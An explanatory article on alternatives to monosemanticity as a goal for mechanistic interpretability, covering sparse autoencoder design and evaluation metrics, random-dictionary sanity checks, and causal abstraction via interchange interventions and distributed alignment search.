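# Weaker goals than monosemanticity for decomposing neural networks

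## Strict monosemanticity and the case for a weaker goal

A unit inside a neural network is monosemantic if it has exactly one meaning. Finding such units became a central goal of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a network does from its internal parts. The plan was to split the network into monosemantic units, learn what each one means, and then work out how they act on one another. This goal turned out to be hard to define and even harder to check, and researchers have since proposed weaker or different goals. Some require only that a decomposition reproduce the network's behaviour at a stated level of detail. Others allow families of units from broad to narrow, units that span several dimensions, or whatever set of units does a particular job well.

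### Neurons, directions and superposition

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes each one through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for the token, called the activation. In many layers, each number is the output of one neuron. Single neurons are usually poor units to study, even though they are the natural choice, because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In the vision model Inception v1, one neuron responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

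One suspected cause is superposition, the storing of more features than a layer has neurons. (A feature here is a property of the input, or of the computation, that the network represents.) Take a layer with two neurons and three features to store. Give each feature a direction in the plane, which is just a fixed mixture of the two neurons, and space the directions 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

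If only feature 2 is present, the activation is d₂. We read a feature back by taking the dot product of the activation and that feature's direction, which means multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. This gives 1 for feature 2 and −0.5 for each of features 1 and 3, and a rule that turns negative numbers into zero removes the −0.5s. This way, three features fit into two neurons. But the first neuron gives the same output for feature 2 as for feature 3, so we can't tell them apart from that neuron alone. When features 1 and 2 occur together, the dot product for each is only 0.5, and when all three occur, the directions cancel and the activation is zero. Superposition therefore works when features are sparse, meaning that few of them are present on any one input.

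Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues first tried to train networks in which very few neurons were active at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with a toy model that has one on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, A to D, each of which determines the next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts the next token perfectly when A is present and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron is polysemantic and fires for A or B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the average loss is lower, at ln 2, about 0.69. For this reason, they gave up on building monosemantic language models and turned to decomposing ordinary ones after training.

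### The sparse autoencoder

Their tool was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which other groups were trying at about the same time. An SAE is a separate, simple model that rebuilds activations from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry, or latent, has a direction dᵢ of length one and a value fᵢ(x) that changes with the input. (Many papers call the entries "features" as well, which blurs the learned entry with the thing it is supposed to represent.)

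Given an activation x, the encoder computes a value for every latent:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a learned vector that determines which activations switch latent i on, b and cᵢ are learned offsets, and ReLU is the rule from the example above that turns negative numbers into zero. The decoder then adds up the directions of the active latents, each in proportion to its value:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

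Training adjusts all of these numbers to make a loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The sum multiplied by λ is the sparsity rule, an L1 penalty that grows with latent activation and so pushes most latents to zero on any given input. The researcher sets λ, the weight of the penalty. Some later designs, known as TopK, instead keep only the k largest latents. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the number of latents active on one input position.

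The loss has no term for meaning, so it can favor a latent that represents two features at once. In the two-neuron example, suppose features 1 and 2 often occur together. Two latents, one for each feature, reconstruct the activation d₁ + d₂ with a total latent value of 2 and an L0 of 2. Because d₁ + d₂ has length one, a single latent for the pair reconstructs it with a total value of 1 and an L0 of 1. If the dictionary has room for the pair latent, adding it lowers the loss.

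Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a 512-neuron layer of a one-layer language model. Their dictionaries had 512 to 131,072 latents, and they studied one with 4,096 closely. They claimed that the latents were more monosemantic than the neurons. They wanted to describe when each latent is active, interpret its effects on later computation consistently with that description, and account for a significant part of what the layer does. They looked for a single measure of success but found none that satisfied them. They stayed agnostic on whether networks really consist of features or whether features are just a convenient description.

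The strict goal goes further by requiring that every unit in a decomposition correspond to "a single concept", in the words of the post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, and that these units cover the whole computation. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage and colleagues, had already described this ideal, using a hypothetical image classifier in which every neuron fires only for one specific visual feature. That paper also listed dictionary learning among the ways to find features hidden by superposition, and Bricken and colleagues applied it to a small language model in October 2023.

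### Five criteria under one word

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argues that this target is underspecified. It separates five criteria that researchers use when they call a unit monosemantic:

- the unit fires on a coherent set of inputs;
- it reliably detects a particular concept;
- its behaviour has a short description in ordinary language;
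- it plays a single causal role in the model's computation;
- it does not split into smaller components.

Suppose a dictionary has a latent for dogs. Every text that activates it mentions a dog, so its inputs are coherent and "mentions of dogs" describes them briefly and well. But it stays at zero on many sentences about greyhounds, so it is a poor detector. When a researcher raises its value, the model writes more about dogs and also more informally, so the latent has two causal roles. A larger dictionary replaces it with one latent per breed.

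A latent could also be indivisible but have no short description in terms of the input. Lewis Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, imagines a latent that works like a program's loop counter, recording how often the network has repeated some internal step. It plays one simple causal role and might well be indivisible, but the texts on which it equals 3 need not have anything in common.

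*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) tested how well several methods separate known concepts. Features typically responded to only one concept, but steering a feature (changing its value by hand) often affected many, even in idealised settings. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) found that, in three models, combinations of structurally defined units matched human meanings much better than the best single unit did. Some of that gain is to be expected, because several units offer more ways to fit a meaning. Still, a unit can be well defined by the network's structure without matching human categories.

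*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* keeps two of the five criteria as definitions. A unit must correspond to one variable that makes a causal difference to what the model computes, and splitting the unit into smaller parts must not improve the explanation "at the chosen level of grain". Some of the remaining criteria provide inconclusive evidence that a unit is monosemantic, and others name properties that make a unit easier for people to understand.

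The phrase about grain weakens the definition considerably, because the dog latent is indivisible for someone who explains the network at the level of species but divisible for someone who cares about breeds. Judging whether a unit is monosemantic therefore requires choosing a level of detail and a measure of when one explanation improves on another. "Monosemantic" then describes how a unit relates to a network and to an analyst's question, which is already close to a weaker goal.

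### What the standard scores leave open

The traditional scores for an SAE are reconstruction error and L0, the number of active latents. Gouki, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, object that these scores do not measure meaning at all. They do not show, for instance, whether a latent distinguishes the senses of one word. Good scores may even conflict with monosemanticity. According to Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, SAEs that reconstruct accurately with few active latents often fail to be monosemantic.

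Automated explanation looks more direct. One language model, the explainer, receives texts on which a latent is highly active and writes a description. A second model, the judge, uses only this description to predict the latent's activation on new texts. The score rises with the accuracy of these predictions.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) shows how a latent with two meanings can get a perfect explanation score. Suppose it fires on mentions of Socrates and on mentions of Los Angeles, together about 0.01 per cent of tokens. A random sample of test texts will probably contain neither. If so, the judge can predict "does not fire" every time and be right, even if the description mentions only Socrates. Better sampling fixes this, but the description "mentions of Socrates or Los Angeles" would still predict the latent perfectly, and a prediction score does not count the concepts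 joined by "or". Counting them requires a list of concepts, which nobody has for a real language model. Zhang and Wang accept this and define monosemanticity relative to a set of concepts at a stated level of detail. They treat explanation scores as proxy evidence that depends on that level, the test texts, the explainer and the judge.

Their own proposal sets a goal for the whole dictionary rather than for single units. They define an atomic interpretable unit as a basic coordinate to which an explanation assigns credit directly, without breaking it down further. Ideally, these units and concepts would match one to one. From this they derive five requirements: no two units represent the same concept, every concept is covered, each unit represents only one concept, every unit fires on some input, and few units are active on any one input. Dictionary size affects nearly all of these. If there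 are fewer units than concepts, some units must represent several concepts or some concepts must be left out, and if there are more, some units must duplicate others or never fire. The right size depends on how finely one divides the concepts, so the choice of grain matters here too.

Zhang and Wang then evaluated more than 600 SAEs with a stricter test, in which the judge reads a latent's description and ranks three texts by how strongly they activate it. They sorted the latents by dominance, the average share of an input's total latent activation that a latent contributes. The judge got 61.8 per cent of rankings exactly right for the most dominant quarter and 64.1 per cent for the rest. Guessing would get about 17 per cent. The gap is small, and in two of the seven SAE designs it was not significant. But the lower score belongs to the latents that contribute most, which are the ones an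 analyst will rely on most. The gap also appeared in 210 synthetic SAEs with known concepts, where no language model was used as a judge.

A pair of latents from the same study shows that counting meanings by inputs can give the wrong number. In an SAE for the small language model Pythia-160M, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They fired 316 and 57 times in the test data, but only 7 times together. When Zhang and Wang separately added each latent's direction to the model's activations on 18 prompts, the two changes had nearly the same effect on later computation (a cosine similarity of 0.94, where 1 means the same direction). The latents may therefore have only one meaning when judged by their effects, even though they respond to different inputs.

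A latent with a high explanation score can also miss many of the texts it should respond to. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) collected 15 texts that activate a latent, had a language model write ten similar ones, and measured the fraction of new texts that activated it, which they call the latent's sensitivity. In a dictionary of about a million latents for Google's small model Gemma 2 2B, most latents had high sensitivity. But of 1,347 latents with explanation scores of at least 0.9, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 of those responded to a fifth or fewer. Poor test texts do not seem to be the reason. In a blind comparison, annotators rated 79 per cent of the texts that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its activating examples, compared with 83 per cent for genuine examples.

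That is about 6 per cent of the well-explained latents, and the sample leaves out rare ones. At the largest dictionary size, the filters removed 79 per cent of latents. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million. A miss counts against a latent if the criterion is reliable detection, but it is compatible with a single causal role, because the network may draw a distinction that the annotators did not see.

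### Linear features without single meanings

Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, questions the expectation that better tools than SAEs will find single-meaning units. Work on SAEs explicitly assumes that networks represent features as directions (the linear representation hypothesis) and that they hold more of these directions than they have dimensions (superposition). In practice, Smith argues, much of it also assumes that each direction stands for something a person can understand in isolation. This does not follow from the first two assumptions, because a network could do all of its computation by combining directions in superposition even if many of those directions were like the loop counter, intelligible only to someone who already understood the procedure around them.

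The weak form of the linear hypothesis is that some or many features are directions, and Smith thinks the evidence for this is good. The strong form is that all or nearly all features are directions. Only the strong form together with the single-meaning assumption implies that a large enough catalogue of latents would describe a network completely. A thousand well-chosen examples of interpretable latents do not establish either the strong form or the single-meaning assumption.

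Smith also doubts that the world divides into simple concepts. Are "dog" and "greyhound" both simple, and is one simpler than the other? A network might represent coloured shapes with six directions, one for each of three colours and three shapes. A large enough dictionary could instead learn nine latents, one for each combination. Each latent would have a coherent set of inputs and a two-word description, but the dictionary would not show that the network handles colour and shape separately.

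The argument is conceptual and does not show that any real network contains a loop counter. Smith also grants that a given latent can be more monosemantic than a given neuron. But the argument does shift the burden of proof, because finding interpretable latents no longer counts as evidence that the rest are interpretable. In a later review of the post, Smith wished the title had said that the hypothesis *is* wrong, and said a regress was probably fatal to versions that include monosemanticity: if a model understands a concept by activating a latent for it, how does the latent understand the concept? On that view, SAEs are still useful as approximations and tools for exploration.

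### Four questions for any replacement

A weaker goal can be vague in its own way, so each candidate has to answer the questions that strict monosemanticity answers badly.

1. Can two analysts compute it and agree? For strict monosemanticity they cannot, unless they first settle on a set of concepts, a level of detail and a judge.
2. What trivial decomposition satisfies it? A dictionary with one latent for every data point gives each latent a perfectly coherent set of inputs, and it explains nothing.
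3. Does it fix one answer? SAEs trained from different random starts share only part of their latents, and researchers have divided single latents into smaller ones, so "one meaning per unit" does not pick out a unique set of units.
4. What result would refute it? When a latent appears to have two meanings, a defender of the strict goal can name a broader concept that covers both, or say that the dictionary was too small and train a larger one.

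## Reproducing a network's activations and outputs

The simplest alternative to monosemanticity is to require that a decomposition can replace the thing it decomposes. Researchers test this by replacing the activation x with the SAE's reconstruction x̂, running the rest of the network, and measuring how much the output changes. Two analysts who use the same network, layer and texts will get the same numbers, and neither has to decide what a latent means.

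### Measuring what the substitution costs

The most direct check compares x̂ with x. The standard score for this is explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

E is the average over inputs, so the denominator is the mean squared error of always guessing the average activation. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that the SAE does no better than that guess. At 0.85, the SAE's mean squared error is 15 per cent of the guess's.

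The error term, ε = x − x̂, is the part of the activation x that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Adding ε back recovers the network's exact output, but that output then depends partly, and perhaps heavily, on a vector the SAE doesn't explain. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, cite earlier measurements in which a significant part of the causal effect on the network's performance ran through the error term rather than the latents.

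Researchers therefore also compare the network's predictions before and after the substitution. Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next, averaged over a text. The increase in this loss shows how much worse the network predicts with x̂ in place of x. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two sets of predictions in full:

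KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the original network's probability for token i and qᵢ is the probability after the substitution. Suppose the original gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the substitution changes these to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. If the first token comes next, the loss is the same as before, but the KL divergence is about 0.04 because the other two probabilities have swapped. A substitute that corrected some of the network's mistakes would lower the loss but raise the KL divergence, so KL divergence better measures whether the substitute behaves like the original.

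### One loss, two very different scores

A loss increase of 0.35 is hard to judge on its own, so many papers convert it into a percentage called loss recovered. Suppose the original network has a loss of 3.0, removing the layer raises it to 10.0, and inserting the reconstruction gives 3.35. Then

loss recovered = (10.0 − 3.35) / (10.0 − 3.0) = 6.65 / 7.0 = 95%

This high score depends heavily on the loss of 10.0 after removal. Removing a layer usually means setting its activation to zero. Many SAEs work on the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to, and zeroing it erases nearly everything the network has computed so far. The loss becomes so high that even a poor reconstruction recovers most of the gap. With a gentler form of removal that raises the loss only to 4.0, the same reconstruction recovers 65 per cent.

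For this reason, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) proposed in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* to measure how much pretraining compute it would take to train a language model with the same loss as the model with the SAE inserted. They had trained an SAE with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4. It scored 98.2 per cent on the zeroing baseline but 10 per cent on the new measure, because GPT-4 with the SAE inserted predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

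The two figures are far apart because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. If loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, an invented but reasonable scaling law, then ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 per cent. In our example the loss rose from 3.0 to 3.35, a factor of 1.117. Training a model to that higher loss takes about a ninth of the compute, since 1.117²⁰ is about 9, so the reconstruction that recovered 95 per cent of the loss recovered about 11 per cent of the compute.

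Neither percentage measures how many features an SAE has missed. The compute figure converts the loss into other units, and the GPT-4 result describes one SAE from 2024. The conversion to compute is still a useful corrective, because most training compute goes into reducing the loss by the last few tenths, and many of the abilities people want to explain presumably come from that reduction.

### Training on outputs instead of activations

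An ordinary SAE learns to minimise the error in the activation, not the error in the output. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers and later layers use only their sum. If the true activation is (2, 1), the substitute (0, 3) has a squared error of 8 but no effect on the output. Now suppose later layers multiply the second number by 100. The substitute (2, 1.1) has a squared error of 0.01 but changes the result by 10. Training on squared error would strongly favour the second substitute in both cases.

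Braun and colleagues proposed training the SAE end to end. They insert x̂ into the network, run the remaining layers, and adjust the SAE according to what comes out, while the network itself stays fixed. They compared three losses:

- standard: ‖x − x̂‖² + sparsity penalty
- end-to-end: KL divergence between the outputs + sparsity penalty
- end-to-end with downstream matching: KL divergence + sparsity penalty + squared error at the later layers

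They tested these mainly on GPT-2 small, whose own loss on their test text was 3.139. Three SAEs from the middle of the network, with similar loss increases, show the difference:

| Training | L0 | Latents in use | Loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with downstream matching | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The end-to-end SAE needed well under half as many active latents as the standard SAE for the same loss. When Braun and colleagues held L0 fixed instead, the end-to-end SAE and the version with downstream matching each increased the loss by less than 45 per cent as much as the standard SAE did. Training them took two to three and a half times as long. Giving the standard SAE a bigger dictionary or more data did not noticeably close the gap, and the version with downstream matching had automated explanation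 scores no worse than the standard SAE's. Standard SAEs apparently use many of their latents to represent patterns in the activations that hardly affect the network's predictions.

Training on the output has its own weakness, because the right output can come from the wrong activation, as it does with the substitute (0, 3). In every later layer of GPT-2 small, the activations were much further from the originals with the plain end-to-end SAE than with the standard SAE. The network was reaching similar predictions through a different computation. For instance, a latent might rely on a transformation in a later layer that the network normally uses for another purpose. An explanation built on such latents would describe a computation that the original network does not perform.

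Plain end-to-end SAEs trained from two random starts also learned quite different latents, so many dictionaries evidently produce nearly the same outputs. Adding the downstream term brought the errors in later layers close to the standard SAE's and made the learned latents similar across random starts. However, it still compares activations in later layers only on ordinary inputs, with the whole reconstruction in place. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports that end-to-end trained methods are less robust than its weight decomposition when the evaluation differs from the training.

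### Perfect scores that explain nothing

A dictionary made of the neurons themselves, with one latent per neuron, gets a perfect score on every measure so far. The reconstruction is exact, the error term is zero, and neither the loss nor the predictions change. But the units are still polysemantic neurons, so we have learned nothing. Rotating the neuron axes gives infinitely many other decompositions that score equally well, so exact reproduction gives no reason to prefer one.

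Sparsity is supposed to exclude decompositions into neurons or rotated axes, because describing an activation with them usually takes very many active units. It does not exclude the opposite extreme, a dictionary with a latent for every data point. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE can reconstruct perfectly with one active latent per input. SAEs used in practice fall between these extremes, with tens of thousands of latents or more and perhaps a hundred active at a time. Researchers hope it is hard to reconstruct activations well under those conditions without finding the network's real features.

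Some evidence against this comes from SAEs that reconstruct about equally well but differ in how well they isolate concepts. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) compared a standard SAE for the language model Qwen3-8B with two variants whose encoders use cosine similarity. Explained variance differed by at most 0.4 per cent, and the scores based on KL divergence and cross-entropy agreed to within 0.001. But a classifier detecting a known concept from a single latent had an accuracy of 0.667 with the standard SAE, compared with 0.808 and 0.813 with the variants.

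### Known features and random dictionaries

In February 2026, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested this hope directly in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They first built artificial 100-dimensional activations, each a sum of about 20 feature directions from a known list of 3,200. They then trained four SAE designs, each with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20 to match the true numbers. They scored each feature's recovery by its cosine similarity to the closest latent direction.

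When all features were equally common, three of the designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a similarity above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9 per cent of the features. In a more realistic version, where some features were about 20,000 times as common as others, all four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others only 7 to 9 per cent.

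The set-up partly explains the second result. With those frequencies, the most common tenth of the features makes up about 63 per cent of all feature activations, so an SAE can explain most of the variance while ignoring most of the features. The equal-frequency result is more troubling because an SAE could not rely on a few common features, yet three designs still learned a different dictionary that reconstructed the activations fairly well.

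The artificial features were active independently of one another, which real features surely are not, so Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated features. TopK with 20 active latents and BatchTopK with 100 had almost the same explained variance (0.897 and 0.891), but the average similarity between true features and their closest latents was 0.644 for TopK and 0.489 for BatchTopK.

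For real language models, whose true features are unknown, the study instead compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs that had been partly prevented from learning:

- **Frozen decoder:** the latents' directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder and offsets learn.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.
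- **Frozen encoder:** the vectors that determine what each latent responds to stay random, while the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

If the usual scores reflect the discovery of features, the ordinary SAE should easily get the best scores. These results are for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, and are averaged over three random starts. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that sees only one or five latents. The causal editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others.

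| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on automated explanation, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs and that current metrics are not enough to confirm that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the evaluations and say explicitly that it is not a verdict against SAEs.

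"Match" slightly overstates the result. The headline comparison takes the best baseline for each metric, so the probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen one. No single baseline matches full training on every metric. Across all the models and layers tested, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Even the soft-frozen SAE leaves 45 per cent more variance unexplained than the fully trained one (0.215 against 0.148).

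It also matters which part is random, because an explanation score depends on the texts that activate a latent. In both decoder baselines the encoder can still learn which texts those are, so a good score is less surprising than it sounds. The frozen encoder is the fairer control for this metric, and it did much worse, with only about 30 per cent of its latents scoring above 0.7 on a test where guessing gives 0.5.

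The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any given feature direction lying within reach of some latent is below 10⁻³¹⁵, but that is the chance of an exact match. A latent that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that start. This is large in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Tightening the limit to 0.95 lowers the reachable similarity to about 0.31. Under that limit, the scores fell to 0.691 for explained variance, 0.637 for single-latent probing and 0.681 for causal editing, so most of the performance remained.

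Ordinary training may not move the directions very far either. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) followed a small SAE on Pythia-160M from random initialization to the end of training. After matching each latent to its closest counterpart, it found an average similarity of 0.895 between the initial and final directions, but the latents' activation patterns changed a great deal. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves that, even in SAEs with perfect reconstruction, two latents can share a direction and have an activation similarity of zero, or have perpendicular directions and an activation similarity of one. A dictionary whose directions stay near their random initial values may therefore have learned a good deal about when each latent should activate.

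There seems to be no paper devoted to answering the study. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) accept its main conclusion, that directions that barely move from their random start can produce high scores. An earlier experiment supports a similar conclusion. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models whose own weights were random, and got latents about as interpretable as those from trained models.

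Some of the near-ties may also arise because the benchmarks are too noisy to detect small differences. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran standard tests repeatedly on one unchanged SAE for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. For single-latent probing, he estimates that two single runs must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be meaningful. The gap between the fully trained SAE and the frozen decoder is 0.029, although that figure averages three training runs. Chanin also found that reconstruction error separated SAEs more cleanly and consistently than any other metric, but the synthetic tests show that it can measure the wrong thing.

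Trained dictionaries do clearly beat random ones on at least one kind of task. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used SAE latents to match corresponding items in formal mathematics, code, biomedical vocabularies and other collections. The control was a random encoder of the same width and sparsity. The trained SAE did significantly better in 16 of 17 comparisons and tied in the other. On formal mathematics it led by 0.10 to 0.55 in mean reciprocal rank, a score that equals 1 when the right match always comes first. The random dictionary did worse than the model's raw activations on every task. A wholly random encoder is easier to beat than the soft-frozen decoder, which this comparison did not include.

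## Matching causal variables under intervention

Causal abstraction compares a network with an algorithm that the analyst proposes. The two should respond in the same way when the analyst changes the same intermediate value in both. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where", because the analyst first chooses the algorithm and then searches the activations for the algorithm's variables. Reconstruction scores compare a network with an imitation of itself, so they don't show which steps lead it to an answer.

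### Swapping one intermediate value

The proposed algorithm is called the high-level model. It has input variables, intermediate variables and an output, with a rule for computing each value from earlier ones. An algorithm for adding three numbers might be:

S = a + b

output = S + c

An alignment is a claim about where the network holds S. It consists of a group of neurons or a subspace (a set of directions treated as one unit, in the simplest case a single direction) and a function that translates activations there into values of S.

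Researchers test an alignment with an interchange intervention. They run the network on a base input and a source input, copy the part aligned with S from the source run into the base run, and finish the computation. Suppose the base input is 2 + 3 + 4 and the source input is 5 + 1 + 6. In the algorithm, the swap replaces the first sum, 5, with 6, so the output should be 6 + 4 = 10. To pass the test, the network must also output 10, although it normally outputs 9 for the base and 12 for the source.

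Suppose the network has a layer of two neurons:

h₁ = 2(a + b) + c

h₂ = (a + b) − 2c

output = 0.6h₁ − 0.2h₂

The base input gives the activation (14, −3), and the source input gives (18, −6). Copying only the first neuron from the source produces an output of 11.4, and copying only the second produces 9.6, so neither neuron holds S. S lies along the direction (2, 1). The base activation is 5 × (2, 1) + 4 × (1, −2), and the source activation is 6 × (2, 1) + 6 × (1, −2). Replacing the base's coefficient of 5 with the source's 6 gives (16, −2), and the output is 10.

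Another algorithm could add b and c first. It gives the same answer to every sum, but it doesn't match the network under intervention because the layer keeps only a + b and c, which don't determine b + c. Interventions can therefore distinguish algorithms that give the same outputs on ordinary inputs.

The score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, state the full condition as an equation. Write L for the network, H for the algorithm and τ for the translation from network values to algorithm values. For every input x and every intervention that sets some part I of the network to a value i,

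τ(L_{I←i}(x)) = H_{τ(I←i)}(τ(x))

Changing the network and then translating the result into the algorithm's variables must give the same answer as translating the change and making it in the algorithm. In practice, researchers test a sample of swaps and insert only values that the network computes on real inputs.

### Learning where a variable lies

Earlier methods tried groups of neurons one after another, which is slow and misses variables spread over several neurons, like S above. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns the subspace instead. It rotates the base and source activations with a matrix R, replaces the first k coordinates of the rotated base with those of the rotated source, rotates the result back, and runs the remaining layers. Training adjusts R to minimize the difference between the network's output and the algorithm's answer, and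 leaves the network fixed. The analyst chooses the layer and the subspace's size, k, although Boundless DAS, a later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns k as well.

Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to compare two pairs of objects and answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does. They proposed an algorithm that first decides whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. In the first layer, with 16 neurons, DAS reached an accuracy of 1.00, while the best groups of neurons from an exhaustive search reached 0.60. In the third layer, DAS fell to 0.50, which is chance. Accuracy also stayed near chance for an alternative algorithm that only stores the first object. These figures are the best of three runs, measured on the data used to train the rotation.

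They also ran DAS on untrained networks. It did no better than chance in small ones, but accuracy rose when the hidden layer was far wider than the 16-number input. DAS can therefore find directions that produce the desired outputs even in an untrained network, if there is enough random structure to search.

### The algorithm sets the level of detail

The addition algorithm can be correct without specifying how the network computes a + b or whether the subspace for S also stores a and b separately. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* requires a unit to correspond to a single causal variable, and here the analyst specifies that variable in the algorithm.

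A second experiment by Geiger and colleagues includes a unit that is correct at one level but can be divided at the next. They used the language model BERT, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word. "He is in a taxi" implies "he is in a car", and negating both sentences reverses the implication. Their algorithm had one variable for whether the first word implies the second and another for negation. DAS found a perfect alignment for both.

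They then trained a second rotation inside the subspace for word implication to find the identity of the first word, and it reached an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.98. The subspace evidently stores the two words, and swapping both also swaps the relation between them. The same test on the subspace for "the first pair matches" stayed at chance (0.50 to 0.51), so that subspace did not split into the objects being compared. The coarse account of BERT is still correct, because it predicts the result of every swap made at that coarse level.

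This freedom also permits a trivial solution, since an algorithm with no intermediate variables matches any network that gets the answers right. A perfect score is therefore only as informative as the algorithm it supports, and the method doesn't help researchers choose which algorithm to propose.

### A swap that works through a dormant pathway

A successful swap shows that changing a subspace can change the output as predicted. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the network may not normally use that subspace. Their simplest example has three hidden neurons. For an input x, the neurons hold (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first neuron is disconnected, meaning that it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is zero for every input.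 The third passes the input to the output.

If we patch from an input of 5 into a run on 1, along the direction halfway between the first two neurons, the activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 5, just as it would if we had patched the third neuron. The patch reads the difference between the two inputs from the disconnected first neuron and adds part of it to the dormant second neuron.

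To look for this in a real model, Makelov and colleagues used GPT-2 small on sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". The right continuation is the name that appears only once. An earlier study had found that the model passes along a signal about which position the repeated name occupies. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for this signal in the residual stream and another in an MLP layer (a block of ordinary neurons) that, according to the earlier study, contributes little to the task. They measured the percentage by which each patch reduced the model's average preference for the right name, in log-odds, so 100 per cent means that no average preference remains.

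| Patched part | Reduction in preference | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing the whole MLP layer did not reduce the preference, but replacing one direction inside it removed almost half. Most of that effect vanished when the part of the direction that doesn't affect the layer's output was removed, as expected if the effect depends on a dormant pathway. Such directions are probably easy to find, because at least 2,304 of the layer's 3,072 dimensions have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues don't reject subspace patching in general, and they consider the residual-stream direction faithful.

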